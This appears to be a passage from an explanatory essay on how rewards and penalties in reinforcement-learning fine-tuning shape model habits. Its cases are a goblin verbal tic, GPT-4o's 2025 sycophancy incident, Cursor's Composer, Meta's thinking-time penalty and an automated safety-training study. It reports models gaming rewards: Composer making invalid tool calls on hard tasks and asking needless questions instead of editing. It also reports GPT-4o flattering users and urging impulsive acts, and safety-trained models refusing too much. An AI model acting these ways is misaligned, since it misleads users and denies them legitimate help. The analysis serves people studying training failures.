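Fine-tuning trains a model to copy whatever is in its examples, including the habit, so the habit can keep growing after the original reward is gone. Staff found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

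GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits this explanation. OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the reused responses, so we can't tell how much of the habit came through them.

### Four remedies

OpenAI's first step was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The drop doesn't show that the model had changed, because total mentions would fall by about two thirds with the same weights if former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else.

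The next two remedies changed the training. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to its prompt in Codex as a fourth remedy. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". A prompt is easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the ban. OpenAI didn't report how often a model trained after the reward and data changes mentioned goblins, so its account doesn't show how well those two remedies worked.

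### Would a penalty have hit real frogs?

OpenAI doesn't explain why it removed a reward instead of adding a penalty, but removal is easier to get right when the cause is known. Suppose the Nerdy reward adds 0.4 points to any response that mentions a creature. Removing the reward eliminates exactly that advantage, whereas a penalty would have to be set at 0.4 points to do the same. A larger penalty would put these responses at a disadvantage even when the creature is relevant.

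The harm to legitimate uses would depend on the question. If a user asks how to look after frogs in a pond, nearly every response mentions frogs and loses the same amount, so the penalty cancels out. The risk is greater when naming the animal is useful but optional. If a user asks what keeps tipping over the bins at night, "probably a raccoon" would score lower than "probably an animal", and the policy would learn to be vague. A judge that checked whether the creature was relevant could prevent much of this, but it would make some mistakes.

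Removing a reward has drawbacks too. The Nerdy reward presumably also encouraged the kind of playfulness that OpenAI wanted, and removing it took away that incentive. Removal also doesn't erase the habit from an existing model. If responses with and without goblins score the same, reinforcement learning doesn't push the model to mention goblins less. Filtering by word can also discard good examples, such as advice on keeping raccoons out of an attic. This is milder than a penalty, because the model only misses the example and isn't trained against it.

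### When thumbs-down feedback encourages flattery

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI described a case where negative feedback may have made a habit worse. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

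OpenAI's update to GPT-4o included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

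A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but sometimes the user just didn't like a correct answer. If users reject candid replies more often than flattering ones, their negative feedback penalises candour.

Changes that seem safe separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the main reward puts a candid reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one. The user ratings reduce this lead by 0.6 points, and the update's other changes reduce it by another 0.6, which puts the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead.

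| Version | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|
| Main reward only | +1.0 |
| With user ratings | +0.4 |
| With the other changes | +0.4 |
| With everything | −0.2 |

If developers tested each change separately, they would find that the candid reply scored higher every time. A penalty on flattery, such as the probe-based one Papadatos and Freedman tested, would be one more term in this sum. A new signal can also weaken the penalty even when the signal has nothing to do with flattery. Under the original GRPO, a signal that doubles the spread of total rewards within a group halves the effect of every existing penalty. Developers therefore need to check λ again whenever they add a reward, even if the penalty and its detector haven't changed.

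OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in their measures, so they partly rewarded the same behaviour as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Restoring it was fast and didn't require anyone to know which change was at fault. But because this reversed all the changes together, the recovery doesn't show how much the user ratings had contributed. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

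### What developers say about penalties they used

Other developers have publicly reported using negative rewards. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer models on the reactions of real users and can release an updated version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the model avoided negative rewards.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Its developers originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Training therefore discouraged failed attempts but not invalid calls, and the model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

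The second problem involved clarifying questions, which the developers wanted in moderation. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being good loses 0.4 points on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, but they don't say what they changed.

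They also tested Composer 1.5 on live users. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures measure the benefit of the whole training process, so they don't show what either correction contributed.

Meta said in 2026 that it had trained its Muse Spark model to answer correctly, with a penalty on thinking time. On the AIME mathematics exam, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens. As with the length penalty in MiMo-V2.6, this penalty may also have led the model to skip checks that matter in other work, and we couldn't tell that from a mathematics score.

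Company accounts can be good evidence that a problem occurred, because developers can see training logs and user traffic that outsiders can't. They are weaker evidence that a remedy worked, because successive models usually differ in their data, rewards and prompts, so an improvement can have several causes. Companies also choose which episodes to publish. Cursor's frequent releases help a little, since less else is likely to change within hours than between two generations of ChatGPT. A comparison with a model trained in the same way but without the penalty would be much stronger evidence.

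### Checking automated safety training for side effects

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested side effects more systematically in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 28% used preference optimisation such as DPO, and 19% included a term that makes unwanted tokens less likely.

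The researchers tested each trained model's general ability on three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a score had to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points for the method to be rejected.

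Methods with smaller losses were still selected. Among the ten in the main results, MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight and GSM8K scores for seven, but IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If training had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. Some of the results share a baseline, which weakens the evidence, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Anthropic nevertheless said in a published summary of the work that the methods improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", though it acknowledged that they might have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

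These tests compare each trained model with the original one. Since most methods combined several techniques, the losses can't be attributed to penalties specifically.

In further experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once. Chen and colleagues added checks for incoherent replies, signs that the model had detected that it was being tested, a significant decline on any one safety measure, and needless refusals. The refusal check had by far the largest effect, accounting for 69 of 73 rejections on the smaller model. The highest-scoring method on that model had a combined safety score of 48.0 but refused too much, and the best accepted method scored only 21.6. Without the refusal check, the researchers would have chosen a model that was safer partly because it refused more requests.

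Even the best accepted method only just passed the refusal check, with a slightly higher refusal rating than the original model (1.047 compared with 1.011 on a scale from 1 to 10). The ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores, not from separate harmless requests, so a model could pass the check and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.
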